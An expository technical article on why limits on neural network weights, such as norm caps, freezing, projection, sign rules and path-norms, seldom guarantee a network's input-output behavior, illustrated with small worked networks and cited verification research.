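# Why constraints on neural network weights rarely guarantee input-output behavior

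## What would it take for a limit on weights to guarantee behavior?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). A training algorithm starts from more or less arbitrary weights and adjusts them over many steps until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. A textbook network may have a few dozen weights, while large language models have billions.

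Engineers restrict weights in many ways, such as capping their size, holding some fixed while the rest train, or removing the part of an update that points in a forbidden direction. Often the aim is only to make training stable or use less compute. Sometimes, though, the restriction comes with a claim about behavior, for example that an image classifier with small weights will not change its answer when a few pixels change, or that a chatbot will keep refusing dangerous requests if its safety-related weights stay fixed. Such a claim may well be true of the networks people have tried, but a guarantee must hold for every network the restriction permits, including ones nobody has trained yet.

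### From weights to functions

In a feedforward network, the simplest common design, numbers flow through a sequence of layers from input to output, without loops. A layer receives a vector y (an ordered list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result:

σ(Wy + b)

Strictly, the entries of W are weights and the entries of b are biases, but "weights" usually covers both. The most common σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinear σ, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication and addition. The last layer normally omits σ so that outputs can be negative. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and each entry in a layer is a neuron. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives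 an example network with three inputs, hidden layers of four and five neurons, and one output, which has 47 weights, including biases.

The vector θ contains all of these numbers. The layout (how many layers, how wide, which σ) is the architecture, and the architecture and θ together determine the function that the network computes, f_θ. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) distinguishes a network, as a set of weights, from the function it computes, called its realization. The realization map takes θ to f_θ. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (Makridakis, 2026) uses the same map to separate parameter space, where the training algorithm searches, from the space of functions that the architecture can represent.

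A constraint on weights defines a region of parameter space, while a claim about behavior defines a set of functions. The map from parameters to functions is complicated, partly because many different θ give exactly the same function.

### Writing the behavior down

Proving that a network behaves well requires a specification of good behavior. A specification requires the output to meet one condition whenever the input meets another. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) calls the input condition the precondition and the output condition the postcondition. In one of his examples, the input is an image of a handwritten digit, made of 784 gray pixels with values from 0 to 1. The precondition covers every image whose pixels are all within 0.1 of the original's, and the postcondition requires the same predicted class. In another example, a network steers an aircraft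 away from intruders by scoring each maneuver and choosing the one with the lowest score. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the aircraft, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. A single input that meets the precondition but not the postcondition is a counterexample and refutes the specification.

Specifications like these capture only part of what people want. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a cat or translate English into Hindi correctly, which is why people train networks to do these jobs. He agrees with the researchers who consider specification harder than verification. "Refuses harmful requests" has no mathematical definition either, so any proof about it has to use a stand-in, such as a fixed list of prompts.

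A certificate is a computed proof that a specification holds for a given network, input region or set of weights. A method for producing certificates is sound if it never certifies something false. A sound method does not need to compute exact values. As *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains, to prove that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a region, it is enough to compute a lower bound on f there and check that the bound is at least 0. The proof is valid even if the bound is well below the true minimum. If the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may violate the specification or the bound may be too loose. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false alarm" for cases where a loose bound leads a sound method to report a violation that does not exist.

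Bounding neurons separately can give a loose bound even for a very small network. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) outputs 0 for every input. When x is between 0 and 1, each of the two neurons also lies between 0 and 1, so bounding them separately shows only that their difference lies between −1 and 1. This is correct, but it doesn't prove that the output stays above −0.5.

A guarantee is vacuous if it rests on a bound that is true but too loose to exclude any behavior of interest. The term is common in statistical learning theory, which tries to bound how often a trained network will err on new data. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a digit classifier's probability of error is below 500%. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, treat a bound on the error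 rate as nonvacuous once it falls below 1. Safety usually requires a tighter bound, and how tight depends on the question. A proof that a collision-avoidance system errs on fewer than 30% of inputs would be nonvacuous by Dziugaite and Roy's standard but useless to an airline.

A certificate also guarantees only the property it specifies. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that proving a prediction stays the same near some input does not prove the prediction is right. The network may be confidently wrong across the whole neighborhood.

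### Containment and usefulness

Let S be the set of weight vectors that a constraint allows, and let G be the set of all θ for which f_θ meets the specification. The constraint guarantees the specification exactly when every θ in S is also in G. We call this the containment test. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) states nearly the same test for networks whose weights follow a probability distribution, which requires reasoning about many θ at once. It defines the "maximal safe set" as all the weight vectors for which every input in a chosen region produces an output in a chosen safe set. Any subset of the maximal safe set also counts as safe.

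A single bad θ in S is enough to fail the test. Training may never find that θ, but the constraint alone does not ensure this, so a guarantee would also require proving something about the training algorithm and the data.

S also has to exclude some weights outright. Elastic weight consolidation, a method for preserving old skills while a network learns new ones, adds a penalty when important weights move. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) objects that a strong enough reward on the new task can override this penalty and damage safety by an arbitrary amount. For the containment test, S is therefore still the whole of parameter space. The paper's own method moves the weights back into an approved region after every training step, which limits S to that region.

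S can pass the containment test without containing a useful network. If S allows only all-zero weights, the network outputs zero on every input, which satisfies many safety specifications. S must therefore also pass a usefulness test, which requires it to contain a network that does the task. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) faces this problem in looking for regions of parameter space within which a model can safely change. A region that holds only the model's current weights is trivially valid, but it rules out every update. The paper therefore looks for the largest region it can certify, because the best network in a large region is at least as good as the best one in any smaller region inside it. It acknowledges that size is an imperfect target, because a region can be large in directions that do not help with the new task.

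Adding weight vectors to S can only make usefulness easier and containment harder, and this trade-off causes much of the trouble with weight constraints. A constraint can fail to yield a guarantee for two reasons. S may contain a θ that violates the specification, in which case no proof exists and the constraint has to change. Or every θ in S may satisfy the specification, but the best available method can prove only a vacuous bound. In that case, a sharper method might still succeed with the same S.

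### A network with two weights

Both tests are easy to carry out by hand on a network with one input, one hidden neuron, one output and no biases:

f(x) = v · ReLU(wx)

Here θ is the pair (w, v), so parameter space is a plane. Let the constraint be |w| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 1, which makes S a square.

One property follows at once. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so for any inputs x and x′

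|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |v| · |w| · |x − x′| ≤ |x − x′|

A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The smallest such number is the Lipschitz constant. Every network in the square has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so containment holds for this property.

Suppose the specification is instead f(1) ≥ 0. The weights w = 1 and v = −1 give f(1) = −1 · ReLU(1) = −1, so containment fails. Every pair with w positive and v negative also violates the specification, and those pairs fill a quarter of the square. A θ drawn uniformly at random from S would pass three times out of four, so a few successful trials are little evidence of containment.

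Lowering the cap from 1 to any smaller positive number c still allows a negative output, since w = c, v = −c gives f(1) = −c². A smaller cap does limit how negative the output can be, because f(1) ≥ −c² for every network that remains. For example, c = 0.3 would guarantee the weaker specification f(1) ≥ −0.1, since 0.3² = 0.09. But that cap also limits the slope to at most 0.09. If the task was to reproduce positive inputs, f(x) = x for x > 0, no admissible network comes close, and the constraint fails the usefulness test.

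Adding the condition v ≥ 0 guarantees the specified behavior. ReLU outputs are never negative, and the product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative, so f(x) ≥ 0 for every x, not only the input in the specification. This argument does not depend on the cap on size, just as the Lipschitz bound does not depend on the sign of v. Whether the restricted network is useful again depends on the task. The pair w = 1, v = 1 reproduces positive inputs and lies in S. (The pair w = ½, v = 2 also reproduces them but lies outside the square.) However, the network cannot perform a task that requires negative outputs.

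### Which inputs, and which weights

The specification f(1) ≥ 0 concerns one input, so anyone can check it for a fixed network by running the network once. A specification for a region of inputs usually can't be checked by running the network on each input, because the region usually contains infinitely many. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts testing, which checks one specific input, with formal verification, which gives a proof for every input in the region. The most studied specification for a region is local robustness, which requires a classifier to assign the same class to every input within some distance ε of a reference input, as in the handwritten-digit example. Proving local robustness for one reference image doesn't prove it for another.

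A specification that covers all inputs is stricter than one that covers a single input. In the two-weight network, w = −1 and v = −1 give f(1) = 0, which is acceptable, but f(−1) = −1, so this θ meets the one-input specification and violates the universal one. Global robustness similarly limits the network's sensitivity across a whole range of inputs. In the definition that Fukuda and colleagues adopt, any two inputs from an entire box of admissible values that lie within ε of each other must produce outputs within δ of each other. A classifier that uses two classes across a continuous range of inputs can't meet a literal version of this for class labels, because it has a boundary somewhere with nearby inputs on either side. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) therefore uses a version that applies only where the network's confidence is high enough.

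A guarantee can also cover a network's average performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim to prove that a network's expected score over a distribution of inputs is at least some number b. Their test case is a small network that picks the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. It has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all and get the exact average, but the resulting proof is very long. At the other extreme, they note, an empty proof is enough for a vacuous bound. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute a guaranteed range for a related quantity, the probability that the output is safe when the inputs follow a given distribution.

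A guarantee on average performance is often closer to what a developer cares about than robustness around a few reference points, but it still allows failure on any particular input. If expected accuracy is 99.9%, an adversary can search for inputs in the remaining 0.1%. If the developer knows the distribution only through a finite sample, the guarantee itself has some probability of failing, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note.

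Any of these specifications can apply to one network or to many. Ordinary verification fixes θ, typically after training, and lets only the input vary. The resulting proof covers only that θ, so it no longer applies after another training step. A guarantee for a set of weights S must hold for every θ in S and every input in the region. This is harder to prove because Wy + b is linear in the unknown y when the weights are fixed, but multiplies unknowns together when W is also unknown. Wicker and colleagues have to handle these products at every layer. The resulting proof still holds after any change to the weights that keeps them inside S. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) describes how research moved from checking single trained networks to checking intervals of weights, and then to bounding the training process itself.

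The constraints used in practice fall into a few families. Norm constraints limit the size of the weight matrices, and *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) studies the functions that remain available under such a limit. Sign constraints keep weights on one side of zero, like v ≥ 0 above. Sharing constraints force several weights to be equal, as in a convolutional layer, which applies one small set of weights at every position of an image. Freezing holds chosen weights at their current values during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines the hope behind much of this work, that a language model's safe behavior depends on an identifiable region of its weights which developers could then protect. Projection methods remove certain components from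 each weight update. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), an update ΔW to a layer must satisfy ΔW·X = 0, where X collects the layer's inputs on a set of harmful prompts, so that its outputs for those inputs don't change. Other methods, including several that *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reviews, correct the weights only after fine-tuning. For certified regions, researchers start with the specification and compute an S for which they can prove containment, whereas a developer who caps, freezes or projects usually chooses S first.

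## How are distances between weights related to differences in behavior?

A cap on weights limits their distance from zero, and a limit on updates restricts their distance from their starting values. Either constraint can guarantee behavior only to the extent that the distance between weights corresponds to the difference in outputs. Networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so we can infer little from a large distance about how much their outputs differ. Nearby weights do give similar outputs, but in a deep network the weights may have to be extremely close.

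### Many weights, one function

The two-weight network f(x) = v · ReLU(wx) computes the same function at (w, v) = (1, 1) and at (1000, 0.001), although these points are about 999 apart. In both cases, f(x) = x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are only 2 apart, but they give outputs with opposite signs at every positive input.

For almost every ReLU network, there are networks with arbitrarily distant weights that compute exactly the same function. This follows from positive homogeneity, the property that ReLU(ct) = c · ReLU(t) for every c > 0. In a ReLU network of any depth, we can multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by any λ > 0, however large, and divide its outgoing weights by λ without changing the function, which is called rescaling symmetry. Networks also have permutation symmetry. Swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with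 all their connections, leaves the function unchanged because the next layer sums their contributions, and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

The 47-weight network from the previous section has hidden layers of four and five neurons, so its hidden neurons can be ordered in 4! × 5! = 2,880 ways, and each ordering allows a separate choice of λ for each of the nine neurons. Each λ gives one direction in which the weights can move without changing the function. The number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function is therefore at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, here 47 − 9 = 38. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have at least two neurons attains this maximum. Rescaling and permutation account for all the redundancy at some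 settings of the weights, but other settings have more, even when no neuron can be removed. In an extreme case described by Petersen and colleagues, the last layer's weights and biases are all zero, so the output is zero whatever the other layers contain.

Much of this depends on σ. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, is not homogeneous. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) builds on earlier identifiability results for tanh networks. Outside a set of weights with zero volume, two tanh networks of the same architecture compute the same function only if one is a copy of the other with neurons reordered or their signs flipped. Each network has finitely many such copies, and none has larger weights than the original.

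### Why normalizing hidden layers may exclude nothing

*Reducing Parameter Space for Neural Network Training* (Qin, Zhou and Xiu, 2018) showed that requiring each hidden neuron's incoming weights to form a vector of length 1 excludes no function that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute. A network can be made to meet this constraint without changing its outputs by dividing each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its weight vector, and multiplying its outgoing weight by the same length. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero can't be rescaled this way, but its output is constant and can be reproduced by a few normalized neurons, so the number of neurons may rise slightly.

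The normalized networks are also dense in the continuous functions, which means that for any continuous function and any bounded region of inputs, some normalized network approximates the function there as closely as desired. This includes badly behaved functions, so if an unconstrained network violates a specification, some normalized network does too, and the containment test fails.

In a deeper network, the same rescaling can be done one layer at a time, moving the scale forward until it reaches the output. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) considers a slightly different constraint, that the absolute values of each hidden neuron's incoming weights sum to at most 1. It finds that this does not meaningfully limit networks with ReLU or other homogeneous activations, because the output weights can absorb the scale of every hidden layer. For non-homogeneous activations,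 the same constraint would exclude many networks.

A cap on every layer, including the last, does exclude functions, since the scale then has nowhere to go. Petersen and colleagues proved that if functions computed under such a cap converge, another network under the cap computes their limit. They conjectured that ReLU networks of a fixed architecture have this property on bounded inputs even without a cap. Lindsey (2026), in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*, disproved the conjecture with a network that has two inputs, hidden layers of three and two neurons, and one output. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 found the counterexample in a search that Lindsey directed. It has the form

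f_M = ReLU(M·g + h₁) − ReLU(M·g + h₂)

where g, h₁ and h₂ are fixed combinations of the three first-layer neurons. As M grows, f_M approaches a function that no network of this shape computes. Dividing the weights into the last hidden layer by M and multiplying the output weights by M keeps the hidden weights bounded while the output weights diverge. A cap on hidden layers alone would therefore admit the entire sequence.

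Normalization can still affect training. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) points out that rescaled copies of a network start from the same function but generally follow different trajectories under gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient-based training. In numerical tests, Qin and colleagues found that normalizing weights improved training and made it less dependent on the starting point. So the constraint may well change which networks training produces, but that doesn't guarantee how those networks behave.

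### Similar behavior, distant weights

Different weights can compute the same function, so one could measure the distance between two networks using whichever weights for the second function are closest to the first network's. The realization map, which takes weights to the function they compute, is inverse stable if this distance is always small when the two networks have nearly equal outputs.

Two networks can behave almost identically even if no weights that compute the first are close to the weights of the second. Petersen and colleagues proved this for essentially every activation function in practical use, for networks with one output and at least three neurons in the first hidden layer. There are sequences of such networks whose outputs converge to zero everywhere in a bounded region, while the weights needed to compute them grow without limit. All-zero weights compute the limit function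 exactly, but no choice of weights for the networks in the sequence stays near zero.

Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How Degenerate Is the Parametrization of Neural Networks*, give an explicit example with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

g_k(x₁, x₂) = k · ReLU(kx₁) − k · ReLU(kx₁ − x₂/k²)

The arguments of the two ReLUs differ by only x₂/k², so for inputs between −1 and 1 the output never exceeds 1/k in size. But in a thin strip of inputs only the first neuron is active, and there the output climbs with slope k². At k = 100, the output stays within 0.01 of zero while the slope reaches 10,000. If no weight exceeds m in size, two neurons can give a slope of at most 2m² in the x₁ direction, so any two-neuron network with this slope must have a weight larger than 70.

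Because of this failure, a rule that keeps weights near their starting values can exclude networks that behave almost exactly like the original. This reduces the rule's usefulness more than its ability to exclude networks that behave differently. The example also shows that comparing outputs can miss large differences in sensitivity, since g₁₀₀ has nearly the same outputs as the zero function but is in places far more sensitive to its input.

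Berner and colleagues recover inverse stability for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, under several conditions:

- The measure of difference between functions must count slopes as well as outputs, which rules out the example above.
- Each neuron must be balanced, with its largest incoming weight equal in size to its largest outgoing weight. Without this, a neuron with incoming weights (r, 0) and outgoing weight 0 contributes nothing, but some weight has to move by at least r before the neuron can compute even a tiny multiple of ReLU(x₂).
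- No two neurons may have incoming weight vectors that point in the same direction or in opposite directions, since such neurons can duplicate or cancel each other. The theorem enforces the ban on opposite directions by requiring two particular incoming weights of every neuron to be positive.

Under these conditions, if the slopes of two functions differ by at most d, some weights that implement the second function are within 4√d of the first function's weights. For example, a slope difference of 0.0001 allows weights within 0.04. Balancing the neurons and merging those that share a direction excludes no functions. The positivity condition excludes some, but the network can represent them again with two extra constant inputs and one extra neuron. Whether a similar result holds for deep networks remains open. Each ReLU neuron outputs zero on half of its input space, so later layers lose information,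 which creates a new kind of degeneracy.

Grohs and Trödler prove that finitely many test inputs can be enough to bound the difference between two deep tanh networks across a whole bounded region. For networks with P weights, almost any 2P + 1 test inputs will do (95 for a 47-weight network). The difference anywhere in the region is then at most some constant times the largest difference on the test inputs, provided the networks' weights lie in a closed and bounded set that avoids certain exceptional weights. If the constant were known, a finite test could therefore bound the difference on infinitely many inputs. However, the theorem proves only that a finite constant exists, and it can be large.

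### Small weight changes, layer by layer

A guarantee for a region of weights needs the other direction, from nearby weights to nearby outputs. On bounded inputs, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an explicit bound. Suppose that every input lies between −1 and 1, no weight exceeds B in size (with B at least 1), and no weight moves by more than η. Then each output of a ReLU network moves by at most

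(2Bd)^H · n · η

where d is the width of the widest layer, H the number of hidden layers and n the number of weights. The proof changes one weight at a time and adds up the effects. For the 47-weight network with B = 1, the constant is 10² × 47 = 4,700, so moving every weight by 0.001 gives a bound of 4.7. One more hidden layer of the same width would multiply the constant by more than 10.

Some of this growth is real, and the rest is slack in the bound. A network with 20 layers of one neuron each, no biases and every weight equal to 1 passes a positive input through unchanged. Raising every weight to 1.1 multiplies the output by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. With 100 layers, the factor would be about 13,800. *Constraining the Outputs of ReLU Neural Networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) describes the general pattern: as long as the same neurons stay active, the output is a polynomial in the weights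 whose degree equals the number of layers.

A sharper bound uses the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Take a ReLU network without biases and with L matrices, and write sᵢ for ‖Wᵢ‖. Change each Wᵢ to Wᵢ + Uᵢ, where ‖Uᵢ‖ = uᵢ. Let hᵢ be the output of layer i before the change and h̃ᵢ its output afterwards. ReLU never increases distances, so

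‖h̃ᵢ − hᵢ‖ ≤ ‖(Wᵢ + Uᵢ)(h̃ᵢ₋₁ − hᵢ₋₁) + Uᵢhᵢ₋₁‖ ≤ (sᵢ + uᵢ)‖h̃ᵢ₋₁ − hᵢ₋₁‖ + uᵢ‖hᵢ₋₁‖

In words, each layer stretches the error it inherits by at most sᵢ + uᵢ, and its own changed matrix adds new error in proportion to the size of the signal. That size, ‖hᵢ₋₁‖, is at most s₁ ⋯ sᵢ₋₁‖x‖. The error at the input is zero, and applying the inequality through all L layers gives

‖f_θ′(x) − f_θ(x)‖ ≤ [(s₁ + u₁) ⋯ (s_L + u_L) − s₁ ⋯ s_L] · ‖x‖

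For the 20-layer chain at x = 1, the right-hand side is 1.1²⁰ − 1, or about 5.7, which equals the change in the output, so a bound that uses only these norms can't be smaller in general. When the relative changes uᵢ/sᵢ add up to some r ≤ 1, the right-hand side is at most 1.72 · r · s₁ ⋯ s_L · ‖x‖. The product s₁ ⋯ s_L also bounds the network's sensitivity to its input.

A single limit on how far weights may move applies equally in every direction. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) criticizes this because networks are much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. In the two-weight network, for example, raising v by 0.001 increases the slope by 0.1% at (1, 1) but doubles it at (1000, 0.001). Staying within 0.001 of the starting weights can therefore limit changes in behavior tightly at one starting point and only loosely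 at another, even when the network computes the same function at both.

### From scores to answers

So far "output" has meant a vector of numbers, but a classifier or language model normally turns those numbers into a choice. The argmax operation selects the option with the highest score. Near a tie, an arbitrarily small change in the weights can change the selection, even though the scores vary continuously with the weights.

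If the output vector moves by at most D, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 · D. The answer therefore stays the same if the margin, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, is larger than √2 · D. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) uses a spectral-norm bound to calculate how much weight change a given margin allows.

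Text generation makes the problem worse. In greedy decoding, a language model repeatedly picks the highest-scoring next token (a word or piece of a word) and adds it to its input for the next step. If a model scores "Sorry" at 5.01 and "Sure" at 5.00 as the first word of a reply, a change of 0.02 in one score can reverse the choice. After that, the original and modified models have different inputs, so a bound that compares their scores on the same input no longer applies. To guarantee an unchanged reply, the highest score has to lead by enough at every step that the change in weights can't put another token first.

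### Measuring distance along paths

The layerwise bound uses relative changes, so it avoids some of the problems caused by rescaling, but not all of them, because each neuron can have its own λ. For example, a network with two inputs and two outputs computes (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)) when both weight matrices are the identity, and the product of their spectral norms is 1. Rescaling one hidden neuron by 10 and the other by 1/10 leaves the function unchanged, but each matrix then has spectral norm 10, so the product is 100.

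Path-norms remove this dependence. A path runs from an input to an output through one neuron in each layer (biases add paths that start partway through). The path-lifting, Φ(θ), lists the product of the weights along each path. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on a path through it by λ and the next by 1/λ, so every product stays the same. The path-norm is the sum of the products' absolute values. It equals 2 for both versions of the network just described. The two-weight network has a single path, whose product wv is 1 at both (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001). Nakhleh and Nowak show that, for a ReLU network with one output, the path-norm never exceeds a certain product of layer norms, and a suitable rescaling makes the two equal.

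Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, turned this into a bound on changes in behavior:

‖f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖_∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute value among the inputs. For a fixed pattern of active neurons, the output is linear in Φ. The proof follows a path from θ to θ′ along which the pattern changes finitely many times. It bounds the change in output on each segment between pattern changes, then shows that the segments' lengths, measured in Φ, add up to no more than the distance between Φ(θ) and Φ(θ′).

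For the 20-layer chain at x = 1, the path bound gives 5.7, which is the true value, while an earlier bound based on the largest weight change gives about 489. In this example, the path bound still grows exponentially with depth, as any correct bound must.

Gonon and colleagues also tested the idea on pruning, which sets some weights to zero to make a network smaller. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, removed between 10% and 80% of its weights, and retrained the rest. Choosing which weights to remove by their contribution to the path-norm gave the same accuracy as the standard method of removing the smallest weights. When they randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, the standard method removed different weights and accuracy fell sharply, while the path-based method still removed the same ones.

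The bound applies only when no weight is positive in one network and negative in the other. Without this condition, it can fail. For example, the weight pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have path product 1, but at x = 1 the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Pruning and small enough updates to nonzero weights don't flip any signs, but long fine-tuning may. The theorem also doesn't cover attention, a central component of the transformers behind today's language models.

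Even where the theorem applies, path distance can exaggerate differences in behavior. Swapping two neurons reorders the entries of Φ, so a network can be far from a permuted copy that computes the same function. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which always outputs 0, has path-norm 2, because the path-norm adds the absolute values of two paths that cancel in the output. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) tested path-norm bounds on the error rates of image classifiers. Networks with many zero weights had much smaller path-norms and still performed well, but the paper left open whether any training method could combine good performance with an informative bound.

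Path-norms also measure only size. Flipping the sign of every output-layer weight and bias turns f into −f without changing the path-norm, so a cap that allows a good classifier also allows one that ranks every class in reverse. Caps on the size of each layer's weights have the same problem. Limiting the path distance from a particular trained network can exclude the reversed network, which is twice the trained network's path-norm away, but the guarantee then depends on first certifying the trained network.

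## Which weight constraints guarantee a property for every input?

A cap on the size of a network's weights allows both a good classifier and one that always gives the opposite answer. Rules about the signs of weights, which weights are equal, and which connections exist can allow one and exclude the other. For a few such rules, a proof of several lines shows that a property holds on every input for every network that obeys the rule, so nobody has to inspect the trained weights.

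### Nonnegative weights

In this section, a function is monotonic if raising some inputs without lowering any never lowers the output. A network has this property if all its weights are nonnegative and its activation function σ never decreases, which is true of ReLU and tanh. The biases can be anything. Suppose that no entry of x exceeds the same entry of x′. Each entry of Wx + b is a sum of inputs multiplied by nonnegative weights, plus a bias, so Wx + b ≤ Wx′ + b. Applying σ to both sides preserves the inequality, so the next layer's inputs are ordered in the same way, and the argument repeats until the output.

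Here is a small example with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂ − 2)

f = h₁ + 2h₂

At (6, 0), h₁ is 11 and h₂ is 4, so f = 19. Raising x₂ to 1 gives h₁ = 12, h₂ = 7 and f = 26. Monotonicity also makes it easy to bound the output over a whole region. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1), so running the network at those two points shows that the output always lies between 0 and 6.

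If the weight 3 becomes −3, the output at (6, 0) is still 19, but at (6, 1) it is 12 + 2 · 1 = 14, so raising x₂ lowers the output. A tester could easily miss this because the altered network is still monotonic on inputs between 0 and 2. The second hidden neuron is now active only when x₁ > 3x₂ + 2, which never happens in that range. One wrong sign among six weights removes the guarantee, but whether the network violates monotonicity in use depends on which inputs it receives.

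A similar sign rule guarantees that a network's output is a convex function of its input, meaning that a straight line between two points on the function's graph never passes below the graph. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (Amos, Xu and Kolter, 2016) requires nonnegative weights everywhere except on connections that come directly from the input, and a σ that is convex and never decreases. ReLU meets both conditions, but tanh isn't convex. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, which makes it much easier to find the input with the lowest output. The paper uses this to complete images by searching for the missing pixels that minimize a network's output.

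The proof again goes layer by layer. The first layer computes Wx + b, which is convex in x whatever the signs in W. Applying a convex, nondecreasing σ to a convex function gives a convex function, and a sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is also convex. Amos and colleagues connect the input directly to deeper layers because nonnegative weights make it hard for hidden layers to carry the input forward unchanged. These connections can have any sign, since adding a linear function doesn't affect convexity. For example, a network can compute the larger of two numbers as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where a direct connection supplies the first x₁.

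### Equal weights and missing connections

A function is equivariant under a rearrangement if rearranging its inputs rearranges its outputs in the corresponding way. It is invariant if the outputs stay the same. *Position: Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures* (2024) considers an image with two pixels. A layer multiplies (x₁, x₂) by a matrix with rows (w₁, w₂) and (w₃, w₄). Swapping the pixels swaps the outputs for every image exactly when w₁ = w₄ and w₂ = w₃. For example, with rows (2, 5) and (5, 2), the input (1, 3) gives (17, 11) and (3, 1) gives (11, 17).

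Applying the same σ to each entry doesn't disturb this, and neither does stacking layers. If P stands for the swap and f₁ and f₂ are equivariant layers, then

f₂(f₁(Px)) = f₂(P f₁(x)) = P f₂(f₁(x))

Adding up the final entries makes the network invariant, because the order of a sum doesn't matter.

Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2017), in *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*, generalized this to any group of permutations. If rearranging a layer's inputs and outputs together moves each weight to a position with an equal weight, the layer is equivariant under that rearrangement. If σ is strictly increasing and weights that aren't forced to be equal all differ, the layer is equivariant under no other permutations. In convolutional layers, the best-known case, shifting the image shifts the output. This holds exactly for circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at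 the opposite edge.

Removing connections so that no path leads from an input to an output guarantees that changing the input can't affect the output. *MADE* (Germain, Gregor and colleagues, 2015) uses this to build a network that estimates probabilities. For each binary input, the network outputs the probability that the input is 1, given the earlier inputs. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the observed values yields the probability of the whole list of inputs. This works only if no output depends on its own input or any later one. Otherwise, the network could copy every input to its own output and assign probability 1 to every list.

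To prevent this, Germain and colleagues give each hidden neuron a number m from 1 to D − 1. The neuron receives only inputs 1 to m and feeds only outputs after m. A path from input d through this neuron to output d′ requires d ≤ m < d′, so no path leads from an input to its own output or an earlier one. In deeper networks, the numbers along a path never decrease, so the same proof applies.

### A Lipschitz bound plus a linear term

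A network can be monotonic without nonnegative weights. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, start with a network g whose weights can have any sign. They cap the norms of its layers so that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in the inputs. They then choose a set I of inputs in which the network should be monotonic, and add a linear term:

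f(x) = g(x) + λ · Σ xᵢ, summed over i in I

If an input in I rises by t and the others stay fixed, the linear term rises by λt. Since g falls by at most λt, f can't fall. For example, g(x) = −|x| meets the bound with λ = 1. Then f(x) = x − |x| equals 2x for negative x and 0 otherwise, so it never decreases.

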